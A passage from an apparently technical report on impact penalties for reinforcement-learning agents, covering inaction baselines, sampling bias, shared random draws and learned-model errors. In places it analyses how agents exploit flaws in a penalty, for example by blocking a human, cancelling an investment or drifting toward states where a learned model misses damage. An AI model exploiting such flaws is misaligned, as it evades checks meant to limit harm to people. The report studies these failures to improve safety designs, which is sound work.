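| Create grey cells, more green cells | 63% | lower |
| Create grey cells, with cells that spawn life at random | 39% | 111% |

The score uses the initial inaction baseline and an exact simulation, whereas the agent trained with a penalty based on stepwise comparisons and one learned function. Training with this penalty lowered the score in all four tasks, which is the best evidence so far that a penalty can work without an environment model outside a toy world.

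These experiments are weaker evidence for the inaction baseline. In the first three tasks, the green patterns stay as they are unless the agent disturbs them, so the starting state would work equally well as a baseline. Turner and colleagues also tested an agent whose penalty counted differences from the starting state. It had fewer side effects than the attainable utility agent in two of those tasks and also did well in the third, though it earned less reward in all three. The baselines differ only in the fourth task, where the simpler penalty penalized the agent for every new cell that appeared by itself. That agent wandered about and usually earned nothing.

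Surprisingly, one auxiliary function was enough, and using four or eight gave worse results. Turner and colleagues suspect that destroying a pattern lowers the attainable value of most reward functions, so almost any one of them can be used to detect the damage. This doesn't explain why adding more functions should hurt. They also consider a less flattering explanation for part of the result, that the penalty acts as an additional learning signal. Once the penalty began, the agent learned its task faster than the agent without one had, and a more competent agent may also destroy fewer patterns by accident.

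The agent's behavior also depended on the penalty's settings. A final β of 0.5 made the agent more cautious, and at higher values the agent stopped moving. Side effects tended to increase with the number of different boards in training, although the penalized agent did better than the unpenalized one even when every episode had a new board. Apart from that comparison, Turner and colleagues tested each agent on the boards it had trained on.

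A learned Q-value can also miss damage that doesn't affect what the agent could do next. In a comment on Vika's post, Alex Turner gave the example of a vase on the other side of the planet, which would never show up in the auxiliary values. A simulated inaction rollout would include that vase, but a deviation measure based on the agent's own options would still leave it out.

### Later work with learned comparisons

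In *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, Turner (2022) presents the method as a way to reduce an agent's impact and says that nothing in the thesis reliably prevents agents from seeking power.

The clearest successor from 2025 is *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination*. Its agent learns Q-values for random rewards from its own experience and is penalized for an action only where a Q-value falls below that of the noop. In a small grid with a vat on the shortest path to the goal, 3.8% of vats survived without the penalty and 99.5% with it. In another grid, a person was trapped in the vat. The agent without the penalty freed the person 98.7% of the time because it took the shortcut through the vat, while the agent with the penalty freed the person 0.3% of the time. Adding a reward for improving the other person's prospects, calculated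 from the same Q-values, raised the rescue rate to 99.8%. Nothing in these grids moves while the agent stands still, so they test the deviation measure and not the baseline.

That agent also updates its Q-values differently. It replaces an old estimate only when the new one is higher:

Qᵢ(s, a) ← max[Qᵢ(s, a), Rᵢ(s, a) + γ maxₐ′ Qᵢ(s′, a′)]

This method quickly finds the best achievable return in a deterministic grid, provided the initial estimates are low. It would give wrong estimates in a random environment, because a single lucky noop would fix Qᵢ(s, noop) at the best outcome the agent had ever seen.

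Two other papers keep the form of the penalty but don't learn the Q-values. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) replaces them with scores that a panel of evaluators gives to a proposed action and to a cautious default. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) extends the penalty to agents that can't observe the whole state, but assumes a transition model and defines inaction as an imaginary action that leaves the world unchanged. The agent can never take that action, so it could not learn the action's Q-value by trying it. The definition also makes the current state the baseline, so changes the agent didn't cause, such as a cloud passing, would count as its impact.

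### Recording a run without the agent

Learned Q-values provide a stepwise comparison. For the initial inaction baseline, an agent without a model can use a recording instead. Krakovna's sampled baseline state, the first repair for the Markov problem, assumed that an inaction model would produce the inaction rollout. A real run of noops does the same job if someone can return the environment to its start:

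1. Start the environment, let the agent take noops for a whole episode, and record the states b₁, b₂, …, b_T.
2. Return the environment to its start and draw a step N at random.
3. Let the agent act, and at each step compare the state it reaches with b_N.

If someone draws a new N for each episode and doesn't reveal it, the agent's expected reward for a step is

r(s, a) − β · Σₙ Pr(N = n) · d(s′; bₙ)

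The sum depends on s′ alone, so the penalty has the Markov property and ordinary Q-learning can handle it. The deviation measure d still needs values for both states, which the agent has to learn from experience.

The Markov property has a price, because the two states no longer belong to the same moment. Suppose that a customer eats the sushi at step 3 of a four-step episode if nobody interferes, and that N is equally likely to be 1, 2, 3 or 4. An eaten dish counts as a loss of 1 compared with an uneaten one. An uneaten dish is no loss compared with an eaten one, since the customer could still eat it, but it counts as 1 if the measure includes all differences. The agent either does nothing or takes the dish off the belt at step 1 and keeps it. Its total penalties are as follows:

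| Baseline state | Losses only: does nothing | Losses only: takes the dish | All differences: does nothing | All differences: takes the dish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same step of the recording | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Random step | 1 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Last step | 0 | 0 | 2 | 4 |

With a random step, half of the possible baseline states come from before the meal, so the meal is a change from them. If the measure counts only losses, the agent does better to take the dish, which is the interference that an inaction baseline was supposed to prevent. If it counts all differences, the agent no longer has a reason to leave the dish alone. Vika's post concludes that a Markovian version of the initial inaction baseline can avoid interference, but this version does so only if the step is more likely to be a late one, after the world has settled. Even then, an agent penalised for all differences would do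 better still by handing the customer the dish at step 1.

Recording the whole run and comparing each state with the recorded state from the same step avoids the problem, but it brings back the dependence on elapsed time. The agent can handle this dependence if its state includes the step count.

The shortest recording is the starting state, which Wainwright and Eckersley used as the baseline when training agents in SafeLife, partly because it needs no simulation. On boards with cells that spawn life at random, their agents tended to destroy those cells rather than let them create new patterns. A longer recording would include some of the new life, but Wainwright and Eckersley warn that a single inaction state is no use as a baseline in a chaotic environment, where two runs from nearly the same start soon diverge.

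If the environment is deterministic and always starts in the same state, one recording is enough for all of training, which adds a single episode to the 10,000 that Krakovna and colleagues used in 2018. If every episode starts on a new board, each board needs its own recording, which roughly doubles the number of steps. To include delayed effects that appear after the task is finished, the agent can do an inaction rollout in the environment itself, taking noops for some time at the end of its run, with the recording extended by the same number of steps.

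A stepwise version would need more than a return to the start, because someone would have to restore the state before every action, let the agent take a noop from there, and restore the state again. Q-learning avoids this by waiting until the agent happens to return to the same state, which is why it works so well in a small grid.

### Comparing policies by running them

The same recording can also be used to compare whole policies. If there is a way to return to the start, Krakovna's other repair, the single comparison of rollouts, requires no model. The agent follows its policy for N real steps, and the deviation of the state it reaches from b_N is a fair sample of the penalty P(π). A policy-gradient method can use this sample just as it would a simulated one.

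So Krakovna's remark that comparing policies requires a complete model is too strong as a claim about estimation, though it holds for an agent that wants to know the penalty before it acts. A recorded comparison penalizes the agent only after it has tried a policy, when any damage has already been done. With enough training the agent will learn to anticipate the penalty and avoid it, but the method doesn't help someone decide whether to run an untested policy in a house.

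Returning the environment to its starting state is also a demanding condition. It means mending the vase, refilling the fridge and erasing the residents' memories of what happened. If all of that is possible, the damage was reversible and side effects were not much of a problem. Recorded inaction is therefore most useful in simulators and test rigs, where an agent can learn caution before it is moved to an environment that cannot be reset. In a simulator, though, one can often copy the whole environment, which gives the agent a complete model to sample from.

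## Sampling error and shared randomness

A simulator that reproduces its environment exactly can still lead to a penalty that is too high. In a random environment, each simulated run shows one of many possible futures, so the agent has to estimate the average value of each branch from a limited number of runs. These estimation errors do not cancel out under either common deviation measure, because the absolute value turns negative differences between the branches into positive ones, and a measure that counts only losses turns gains into zeros.

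### Why sampled penalties come out too high

Suppose V is 1 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails, and the agent's actions don't affect the coin. V averages 1/2 whether the agent acts or takes the noop, so the true difference is 0. If each branch is simulated once with a separate flip, the flips agree half the time, giving a difference of 0, and otherwise the difference is 1 or −1. These differences average 0, but their absolute values average 1/2. If the measure counts only losses, the average is 1/4.

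This is a case of Jensen's inequality, by which the average of f(X) is at least f of the average of X for any convex function f. A function is convex if a straight line between two points on its graph never runs below the graph, as with the absolute value. If L is the average sampled loss and G the average sampled gain, the true absolute difference is |L − G|. The average of the sampled absolute differences is L + G, which is too high by twice the smaller of L and G. A measure that counts only losses is too high by half that much. The penalty is therefore correct for an action whose sampled effects all go in one direction, such as smashing a vase that might have broken anyway. In the coin example, L and G are both 1/4, so the true difference is zero and the whole penalty is error.

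The agent can reduce the error by averaging many runs in each branch and penalizing the difference between the averages, but the error shrinks slowly. With n runs per branch, the false penalty for all differences is about 1/√(πn).

| Runs per branch | False penalty, all differences | False penalty, losses only |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.250 |
| 10 | 0.176 | 0.088 |
| 100 | 0.056 | 0.028 |
| 1,000 | 0.018 | 0.009 |
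| 10,000 | 0.006 | 0.003 |

Adding more auxiliary functions doesn't help, because the errors all have the same sign. *Unbiased Monte Carlo estimation for the expected value of partial perfect information* (2016) describes the same upward bias in decision analysis, where an analyst estimates the payoff of several decisions from samples and keeps the highest. A penalty that counts only losses does the same with two values, keeping the higher of the sampled difference and zero. *On Nesting Monte Carlo Estimators* (2017) proves that putting a noisy but unbiased estimate into any strictly convex function produces a biased result. The absolute value has no equally simple fix, but a designer willing to penalize the squared difference can avoid the bias by multiplying the differences from two separate pairs of runs, since the product averages to the square of the true difference.

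An agent that computes the penalty after acting is in a worse position, because it has observed only one outcome of its action. Even if it simulates the noop a million times and finds that V(b) averages 1/2, the V(s′) it observed is either 0 or 1, so the absolute difference is always 1/2. In a deterministic environment, an agent that waits to observe s′ needs only an inaction model, but in a random one it also needs the average value that follows its action. It can learn this average by taking the action in the same state many times. The attainable utility penalty uses such averages when it subtracts one learned Q-value from another, so only the remaining noise in those Q-values inflates the penalty.

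### What the false penalty does to behaviour

If the penalty for the noop is always zero, as it is in the attainable utility formula, every other action in a noisy environment carries a false penalty, which gives the agent a reason to do nothing.

If the designer instead estimates the penalty for the noop in the same way as for other actions, its two simulated branches also differ by chance. The agent can then no longer avoid the penalty by doing nothing, but it may be able to by removing the randomness. In the room where a human knocks over a vase 10% of the time, suppose the branches are independent and the measure counts only losses. Leaving the human alone then has an expected penalty of 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, the chance that the vase survives in the baseline branch and breaks in the other. Blocking the human reduces the penalty to 0. The agent gained the same 0.09 by interfering under the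 future task method. If the measure counts all differences, the expected penalty is 0.18 for leaving the human alone and 0.10 for blocking. The true averages give the opposite order, with 0 for leaving the human alone and 0.10 for blocking.

An example in *Counterfactual harm* shows how costly this can be. Alice has invested $80 and expects a return that is normally distributed with a mean of $100 and a standard deviation of $100. Her AI assistant can leave the investment alone, make a clever trade that adds $10 for certain, or cancel the investment and give back the $80. If V is the amount Alice receives and the baseline is to leave the investment alone, the absolute penalties are as follows:

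| Action | Difference of averages | Independent pairs | Same market in both branches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the investment alone | $0 | $113 | $0 |
| Add $10 | $10 | $113 | $10 |
| Cancel the investment | $20 | $81 | $81 |

With independent pairs, cancelling has the lowest penalty, although it costs Alice $20 on average. The paper reports similar behaviour from an assistant that maximizes the average return minus a penalty for variance. This assistant is penalized for market swings as if it had caused them, so it never chooses the free $10, however strong its aversion to risk, and will shrink or cancel the investment instead.

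Wainwright and Eckersley's agents destroyed randomly generated patterns because the baseline was the starting state. Sampling error can create the same incentive even with an inaction baseline.

### Running both branches with the same draws

With shared randomness, the two simulated branches use the same random draws and differ only in the agent's action. In the coin example, both branches contain the same flip, so the difference is exactly 0 in every pair and one pair is enough.

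Statisticians know this method as common random numbers. If X and Y are the values in the two branches, then

Var(X − Y) = Var(X) + Var(Y) − 2 Cov(X, Y)

where Var is the variance and the covariance Cov measures how far X and Y move together. For two separate coins the covariance is 0 and the variance of the difference is 1/4 + 1/4 = 1/2. For a shared coin the covariance is 1/4 and the variance is 0.

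The method also helps when the action has a real effect. Suppose the agent plays music, which distracts the human and raises the chance of a broken vase from 10% to 15%. A simulator can draw a number U between 0 and 1 and break the vase if U is below 0.10 without the music or below 0.15 with it. The branches then differ only when U falls between 0.10 and 0.15, so the average absolute difference is 0.05, the true change in probability. If each branch used an independent draw, the average absolute difference would be 0.22.

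*Noise-free comparison of stochastic agent-based simulations using common random numbers* (Klein, Abeysuriya and colleagues, 2024) applies the method to disease models that simulate each person separately. Without matched random draws, even a vaccine that can only help may appear to increase disease. Matching the draws reduced the number of simulations needed for a given accuracy, by more than a factor of ten in some applications.

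Even if both branches start from the same random seed, the same event can receive a different random number in each. A seed fixes a sequence of numbers, and a typical simulator takes the next number in the sequence whenever it needs one. Buffalo, Pearson and Klein (2026), in *Realizing Common Random Numbers*, give the example of a placebo vaccine that protects nobody. The simulator still draws a number to check whether the vaccine worked, so every later event receives a different number than it would have without the placebo. In the same way, if a robot bumps a chair and the simulator draws a number for how far the chair slides, whether the human later stumbles will depend on a different number than in the inaction branch. The two branches are soon as unrelated as if they had used separate seeds.

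Buffalo and colleagues solve this by computing each random number from the seed and a label for the event, such as "human stumbles at step 12", instead of from its position in the sequence. Klein and colleagues give each type of decision its own sequence, restart it from a known point at every time step, and assign each simulated person a fixed place in it. The branches may contain different numbers of births, so a number drawn for the parent determines the place of anyone born during the simulation.

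Some events happen in only one branch. If the robot never bumps the chair in the baseline branch, for example, there is no slide to compare. This is harmless as long as the extra draws don't change which random numbers the other events use. A designer can test for such changes with a placebo action that uses random numbers but has no effect on the environment. If its penalty is above zero, the draws are misaligned, but a penalty of zero doesn't prove that they are aligned everywhere.

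### Changed odds and changed outcomes

Shared randomness can make estimation more efficient, but it can also change the quantity being estimated if the agent applies a nonlinear function to the difference in each pair before averaging. Suppose an action reverses the coin's effect on V, so that V is 1 for heads after a noop but 1 for tails after the action.

| What the action does | Difference of averages | Independent pairs | Shared draws |
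|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves the coin alone | 0 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Swaps the meaning of the coin | 0 | 1/2 | 1 |
| Sets V to 1 whatever the coin does | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

The penalty from independent pairs is the same in all three cases, so it carries no information about what the action did. The other two columns differ for the swap because the difference of averages measures whether the action changed the odds, while shared draws measure whether it changed what happened. Swapping the coin leaves the odds at 1/2, but the result is always the opposite of what it would have been without the swap.

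Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee (2026), in *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning*, put these questions on separate levels of a hierarchy. Before braking, a driver might ask "If I brake hard, will I avoid an accident?", which is about the probability of an accident given that action. Asking afterwards whether braking prevented the accident is about what would have happened on that occasion without braking.

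Armstrong and Levinstein favour comparing probabilities. In their example, an AI makes breakfast on the day of a close election and serves a capricious voter apricots instead of biscuits. This leads the voter to choose Alice, who wins by that one vote. They argue that the breakfast should count as low impact because any number of trivial events could have swung such a close election. With shared random draws, the AI would incur the full penalty for changing the election result. If one instead compares the probability that Alice wins with the AI on and off, the penalty is close to zero, since nobody could have predicted the effect of the apricots.

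Krakovna and colleagues argued in 2020 for comparing outcomes, because they want the agent neither to block the clumsy human nor to break the vase itself. Comparing odds can miss both. If the agent blocks the human and then breaks the vase itself one time in ten, the vase's chance of survival stays at 90%, so the difference of averages is 0. Comparing outcomes with shared draws gives an average absolute difference of 0.18.

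*Counterfactual harm* gives a less contrived example, comparing two treatments for a disease that half of untreated patients survive. The first cures 60% of patients and has no effect on the rest, half of whom recover anyway. The second cures 80% and kills 20%. Both have a recovery rate of 80%, but only the second kills patients who would otherwise have lived. In the paper's model these are 10% of all patients, and doctors prefer the first treatment for this reason. The paper also proves that expected benefit minus expected harm always equals the difference in expected utility. Relative to no treatment, this difference is 0.3 for both treatments (0.3 − 0 for the first and 0.4 − 0.1 for the second). A plain difference therefore gives the same result whether one compares probabilities or individual outcomes. The two comparisons differ only when the penalty is a nonlinear function of the difference.

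Comparing outcomes works badly in a chaotic environment, where even the smallest movement eventually changes the weather. Lindner and colleagues warn that every action will then seem to have a large impact, so the agent will do nothing unless the designer lowers the penalty until it hardly restrains the agent. They suggest comparing the probabilities of states while averaging over external disturbances, but in 2021 they knew of no penalty that did so. The original bias remains if the agent estimates these probabilities from samples. With 100 runs per branch, the estimated chance that a fair coin lands heads differs between the branches by 0.056 on average, even if the action doesn't affect the coin.

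Odds also depend on how accurately the agent predicts. If it can predict exactly how the voter will react to apricots, the choice of breakfast changes Alice's chance of winning from 0 to 1. As the agent's predictions improve, comparing odds becomes more like comparing outcomes. Lindner and colleagues likewise expect the incentive to do nothing to grow as agents predict more accurately. They don't think limiting the agent's predictions is a good solution, because an agent needs them to avoid side effects.

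### Why transition probabilities are not enough

A structural causal model makes it clear what an agent needs to know in order to compare outcomes. It writes each outcome as a fixed function of the state, the action and noise:

s′ = f(s, a, u)

The noise u contains all the randomness, so s, a and u together determine the outcome. With shared randomness, the simulator changes a and keeps u. *Counterfactual Rollouts for Offline Contrastive Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (Huang, Bo and Zhang, 2026) uses the example of a corridor beside lava, where u is the wind. An expert who can feel the wind moves forward when it is favourable and pauses when it is not. If the expert paused, moving forward at that moment would have ended in the lava, even if the wind is usually favourable.

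The transition function p(s′ | s, a) gives only the total probability of all the noise that leads to s′. In the coin example there are four kinds of noise, depending on the value of V after each action:

| V after the noop | V after the action | Probability if the action leaves the coin alone | Probability if it swaps the meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1/2 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 1/2 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1/2 |
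| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1/2 |

In both models, V is 1 half the time, whether the agent takes the noop or the action. Their transition probabilities are identical, but the penalty with shared draws is 0 in one and 1 in the other, and a mixture of the two can produce any value in between. More experience doesn't determine the penalty, because on each occasion the agent sees the result of acting or of doing nothing, never both. Similarly, the statistics alone are consistent with the second treatment killing only patients who would have died anyway, or only patients who would have lived, so it could harm anywhere from 0 to 20% of patients.

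A model that gives p(s′ | s, a) for every action, which this report has so far called complete, is therefore not enough to compare outcomes. One response is to calculate the range of answers that fit the transition probabilities. *Robust Counterfactuals for Markov Decision Processes under Statistical and Causal Uncertainties* (Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti, 2026) derives formulas for the bounds of this range, which also allow for transition probabilities estimated from limited data. Without the formulas, the calculation has to consider every way of assigning a next state to each pair of state and action, and a world with 100 states and 5 actions has 100⁵⁰⁰ such assignments.

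Without further assumptions, the bounds are often too wide to be informative, as in the coin example. Lally and colleagues narrow them with two assumptions. One is counterfactual stability, under which a different action changes the outcome only if it makes some other outcome more likely relative to the one observed. Swapping the coin changes no probabilities, so this assumption rules out the swap and sets the penalty to 0. That is a sensible guess for most coins, but it comes from the assumption rather than the data.

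A simulator's programmer chooses a function f, perhaps unintentionally. In the music example, the programmer could have made the vase break when U is above 0.85 in the music branch, instead of below 0.15. The chance of a broken vase would still be 15%, but the penalty with shared draws would rise from 0.05 to 0.25. Kim and colleagues, who train counterfactual world models, can accept any f that fits the transition probabilities, because their policy gradients remain unbiased. But an impact penalty based on outcomes depends on which f the designer uses.

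### Stopping rollouts at random

The discounted rollout value RV(s) averages over time as well as chance, and an agent can estimate both averages by sampling. The weights on the time steps can be read as probabilities, so the agent can simulate noops, stopping with probability 1 − γ before each one, and record V in the final state. The expected value of this record is exactly RV(s), with no error from cutting off the series. A run takes 9 noops on average for γ = 0.9 and 249 for γ = 0.996, where summing the series directly takes 1,149 terms to keep the error within 1%. However, a single run can be far from RV(s). For the vase that breaks on the belt after two steps, each run with γ = 0.9 records either 0 or 1, and the average is 0.19.

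The difference between two such estimates is also unbiased, but the bias returns if the agent applies a nonlinear function, such as the absolute value, to each sampled difference. This happens even in a deterministic environment, because the stopping time is random. Suppose the vase is on the belt in both branches and will break after two steps whatever the agent does. If each branch stops at its own random time, the vase will be intact in one and broken in the other with probability 2 × 0.19 × 0.81 = 0.31. The agent's expected penalty is then 0.31, even though its action changed nothing. If both branches stop at the same time, the penalty is 0.

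Sharing the stopping time doesn't remove the bias when an action helps at some times and hurts at others. Suppose a lift moves between two floors at every step, and V is 1 when the agent could board it immediately and 0 otherwise. An action that puts the lift one step out of phase changes V at every step, so each sampled absolute difference is 1. The gains and losses nearly cancel over time, and with γ = 0.9 the rollout values differ by only 0.05. The 2018 formula of Krakovna and colleagues takes the absolute value of the difference between the rollout values, so its penalty is 0.05. The random-length comparison that Krakovna proposed in 2020 is defined as an average of absolute differences, so the sampled absolute difference is an unbiased estimate of that penalty.

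One shortcut for the 2018 formula is to draw a single stopping time per step, apply the nonlinear function to the difference, subtract the result from the reward and leave the averaging to Q-learning. This applies the function before averaging and would penalize the lift action by 1. An agent can avoid this by first learning the rollout values from its noops, which averages over both stopping times and random events, and applying the function to their difference only when it computes the penalty. The penalty then measures changes in the odds, because the learned averages contain no record of which random events occurred together.

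## Learning the missing model and the errors this brings

An agent rarely gets a perfect inaction model. It usually has to learn its model from what happened after its own noops, so each predicted step will be slightly wrong. These errors build up over a rollout, and the agent's past behavior determines where they are largest.

### How errors build up along a rollout

The total variation distance between two probability distributions is the largest difference in the probability they give to any event. If a vase has a 2% chance of breaking in the next step and the model predicts 3%, the distance is 0.01. Suppose the model's prediction of the next state is always within ε of the true distribution, and V lies between 0 and 1.

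Picture the real environment and the model running side by side from the same state while the agent does nothing. As long as both are in the same state, one can match their random draws so that they part with probability at most ε per step. After k noops they have parted with probability at most kε, so the average of V differs between them by at most kε. The weights of the rollout value turn this into

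(1 − γ) · [γε + 2γ²ε + 3γ³ε + …] = εγ/(1 − γ)

The factor γ/(1 − γ) is the average number of noops in a rollout that stops at random, so the bound is the error per step, ε, times the average number of predicted steps. With ε = 0.01 and γ = 0.9, the rollout value is wrong by at most 0.09. With the same ε and γ = 0.996, the bound is 2.49, which is too large to be informative because the value lies between 0 and 1.

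This is a version of the simulation lemma, a standard result on planning with imperfect models. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, point out that its usual proof lets a model misplace more than all of the probability there is. Two runs that have parted can't part again, and the chance that they are still together after k steps is at least (1 − ε)ᵏ. For a rollout value, their corrected bound comes to

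εγ/(1 − γ + εγ)

They also prove that no smaller bound holds in general. In their worst case, a state lasts forever, but the model gives it a small chance of ending at each step. For example, the model might predict that an untouched vase on a shelf has a 1% chance of breaking at each step, when in fact it never breaks. With γ = 0.996, the vase's rollout value should be 1, but the model gives 0.29.

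| Discount factor γ | Simple bound at ε = 0.01 | Corrected bound at ε = 0.01 | Largest ε that keeps the corrected bound at 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.083 | 1.2% |
| 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.11% |
| 0.996 | 2.49 | 0.71 | 0.045% |

Errors in V have a smaller effect. The weights sum to 1, so if V is wrong by at most δ in every state, this adds at most δ to the error in the rollout value, whatever the discount factor. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) draws the same contrast between errors in a learned reward function and errors in the learned transitions.

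A penalty compares two rollout values, and their errors can have opposite signs. Suppose the model also gives a smashed vase a 1% chance per step of being replaced with one that lasts. The smashed vase then has a rollout value of 0.71 and the vase on the shelf 0.29, so smashing it looks like an improvement and a penalty that counts only losses would be 0. The baseline branch also has one more predicted step, because the agent observes s′ but has to predict b. The simple bound on the baseline branch's error is ε/(1 − γ), or 0.10 at γ = 0.9. Adding the bound for the other branch, the difference can be wrong by up to 0.19.

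The model's error cancels if the action is the noop and the agent simulates both branches from s. Both branches then consist of the same noops from the same state, so the model gives the same average for both and the penalty is 0, however bad the model is. This is not guaranteed if the agent waits to observe s′, because it then compares an observed state with a predicted one. If its model fails to predict that the customer eats the sushi at this step, the agent appears to have caused a loss by taking the noop. It can avoid this by using s′ as the baseline state whenever it took the noop.

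For every other action the errors remain, and training favours actions whose errors benefit the agent. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) calls a model exploitable if one policy scores higher than another in the model but lower in the real environment. The paper proves that this is essentially unavoidable when the set of available policies is large enough, unless the model ranks them all correctly or all equal. It also uses Lobel and Parr's bound to derive a horizon within which a weaker guarantee against exploitation holds. An agent with a learned inaction model doesn't plan its task in that model, but it can still drift towards states where the model fails to predict the damage that follows. If the model doesn't predict that vases fall from the edges of tables, the penalty gives the agent no reason to keep them away from the edge.

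### Too few noops

The bound assumed an error of at most ε in every state. Training normally controls only the average error on the data, which contains few noops if the agent rarely takes them. Suppose the agent has five actions including the noop, never prefers the noop, and picks an action uniformly at random on 10% of its steps, so that it takes the noop on 2% of them. A model with an average error of 1% over all transitions could then have no error on the other four actions and an average error of 50% on the noop.

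A second version of the simulation lemma in *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* splits the error into the bias of the learned model and the divergence between the policy being evaluated and the policy that collected the data. An inaction rollout evaluates the policy that always takes the noop. The busy agent's policy differs from that one by 0.98 in total variation, where the maximum is 1, so its data are about as poorly suited to this evaluation as they could be.

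Rare events make the shortage worse. If a vase on a shelf has stayed whole through n noops, the agent can rule out, with 95% confidence, only breakage rates above roughly 3/n. To bring that bound below the 0.045% in the table, the agent has to see the vase survive about 6,700 noops on the shelf. If 2% of its steps are noops, that takes about 336,000 steps. A model that generalises across shelves and vases needs less experience of each, but it may also apply a mistake about one to all the others.

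The agent in Krakovna and colleagues' 2020 paper assumed that a noop would change nothing in any state where it had never tried one. This is a good guess for a shelf, but with a conveyor belt it makes the current state the baseline, so the agent counts the belt's movement as its own effect.

*Learning Impact in RL*, a short forum post, suggests a way to use the other 98% of the data. The agent would predict the next state as the sum of two learned parts, one for how the world moves by itself and one for what the action adds. Every transition would help train the first part, whatever the agent did. The author had no theory of when this would recover the correct split, and it may not, because anything that depends only on the state can move from one part to the other without changing the sum. For example, if the agent always nudges the vase, we can't tell from the two parts whether the vase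 moves by itself. Fixing the action's part at zero for the noop removes this ambiguity in principle, but checking the split then requires noops again. The author also doubted that the agent could learn a good enough representation of the world for such sums to make sense, and expected the method to miss long-term effects.

A designer can instead make the agent pause at random moments. Pausing on a tenth of all steps slows the task by about a tenth and yields five times as many noops as the busy agent would otherwise take. These noops also occur in the states where the agent works, unlike those recorded by a camera left running in an empty room.

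### When the agent waits only if it is safe

More data does not help if the agent chose when to wait. Suppose a robot often finds a pot on the stove. Half the time the heat is high, and the pot boils over unless the robot turns the heat down. Otherwise the heat is low and nothing happens. The robot can see the heat setting, so it intends to turn the heat down when it is high and wait when it is low. To explore, it does the opposite 10% of the time.

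| Heat | Intended action | Robot waits | Robot turns the heat down |
|---|---|---|---|
| low | wait | 45% of all cases | 5% |
| high | turn down | 5% | 45% |

An inaction model that includes the heat learns the correct probabilities. The robot waited in 50% of cases, and the pot boiled over in only a tenth of those, so a model that leaves out the heat learns a 10% risk. If the robot now puts a pot on the stove without regard to the heat, the penalty from an inaction rollout reflects that 10% risk, although the real chance that an unattended pot boils over is 50%.

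The same error can be harmless in other situations. If the pot was already on the stove and the robot goes to sweep the floor, both branches contain an unattended pot, so the error cancels when one average is subtracted from the other.

*Causally Correct Partial Models for Reinforcement Learning* (Rezende, Danihelka and colleagues, 2020) traces this kind of error to anything that the policy uses and the model omits. In that paper, a partial model leaves out some of what the agent observes, whereas Krakovna's partial model leaves out actions. A model of the noop alone avoids the problem as long as it has all the information the agent used in deciding to wait, which it probably won't have in a house full of people and appliances.

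In their example, an agent walks into a forest and meets a teddy bear or a grizzly bear with equal probability. It can run away for a reward of 0, or hug the bear for a reward of 1 if it is a teddy and −0.5 if it is a grizzly. Always hugging the bear earns 0.25 on average. A model that predicts reward from the agent's actions alone, without information about which bear appeared, is trained on data from an agent that hugs only teddies. It therefore estimates the reward for entering the forest and hugging at close to 1. If the agent can also stay at home for a reward of 0.6, planning with this model leads it to enter the forest, where even perfect behaviour earns only 0.5 on average.

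Their remedy is a backdoor adjustment, a standard correction from causal inference. The model also takes as input a variable z that lies between what the agent saw and what it did, and averages over it:

p(outcome | do(noop)) = Σ_z p(z) · p(outcome | z, noop)

Here do(noop) means that the agent takes the noop regardless of what it sees. A convenient z is the action that the agent intended before exploration changed it. In the kitchen, the robot intends to wait half the time, and in those cases the pot never boils over if the robot waits. The other half of the time it intends to turn the heat down, and the pot always boils over if the robot waits instead. The average probability of boiling over under do(noop) is 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.5, which is correct even though the model still does not include the heat.

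The correction uses only the 5% of cases in which the robot waited by accident while the heat was high. Rezende and colleagues therefore require every action to have a nonzero probability whatever the agent intended. At each step of an inaction rollout, the model also has to predict what the agent would have intended before replacing it with a noop, so it must model the agent as well as the world. Its predictions about inaction still stay correct if the agent later changes its policy.

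The first test avoided learning error by deriving the models that would result from 500 random policies in the forest. As the policies improved, the uncorrected model increasingly overestimated what the agent could achieve, while the agent could always achieve what the corrected model predicted. In a small version of Pac-Man, planning with an uncorrected model earned visibly less reward. In a 3D maze where food appears at random on one of two sides, the corrected model rightly predicted food at the end of about half its rollouts, while the uncorrected one was too optimistic. The first result is a problem for an impact penalty, because the better an agent becomes at intervening when necessary, the safer inaction will look in its data.

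Later work has mostly described where the problem arises. *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) presents confounded partial models as a general hazard of model-based reinforcement learning. *Why Online Reinforcement Learning is Causal* (2024) argues that an agent learning from its own actions gets correct estimates, and that the problem arises when the data come from someone who saw signals the learner lacks. *Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2023) notes that most methods assume some recorded variable makes the correction possible, which isn't always true in practice.

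When no such variable exists, one can still calculate a range. Huang and colleagues, whose expert could feel a wind that the learner could not, use bounds that the economist Charles Manski introduced in 1990. These bounds use the recorded outcome whenever the demonstrator took the action and allow any outcome in all other cases. In the kitchen, the robot waited half the time and the pot boiled over in a tenth of those cases, so the chance that an unattended pot boils over is at least 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05 and at most 0.05 + 0.5 = 0.55. The true chance is 0.5. For an agent that waits on 2% of occasions, with the same record, the range runs from 0.002 to 0.982. The width of the range equals the share of occasions on which the agent did something else, so rare noops and confounded noops are hard to separate in practice.

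Pausing at random solves both problems, because the pauses are then no more likely when the heat is low. But it also causes some pots to boil over during training.

### Editing an observed run

An ordinary inaction model has to predict everything that happens while the agent does nothing, including the behaviour of people and the weather. Much of this happened in front of the agent while it was acting. Kim and colleagues exploit this with counterfactual world models, which they built for learning policies. An ordinary model gives p(s′ | s, a). A counterfactual model gives

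p(s′ | s, a, o), where o = (ŝ, â, ŝ′)

is a transition that the agent observed, from state ŝ through action â to state ŝ′. The model predicts what action a would have led to under the same chance events. Kim and colleagues compare the difference to that between generating a picture and editing one. The state s need not equal ŝ, so the model can continue a changed run step by step alongside the recorded one.

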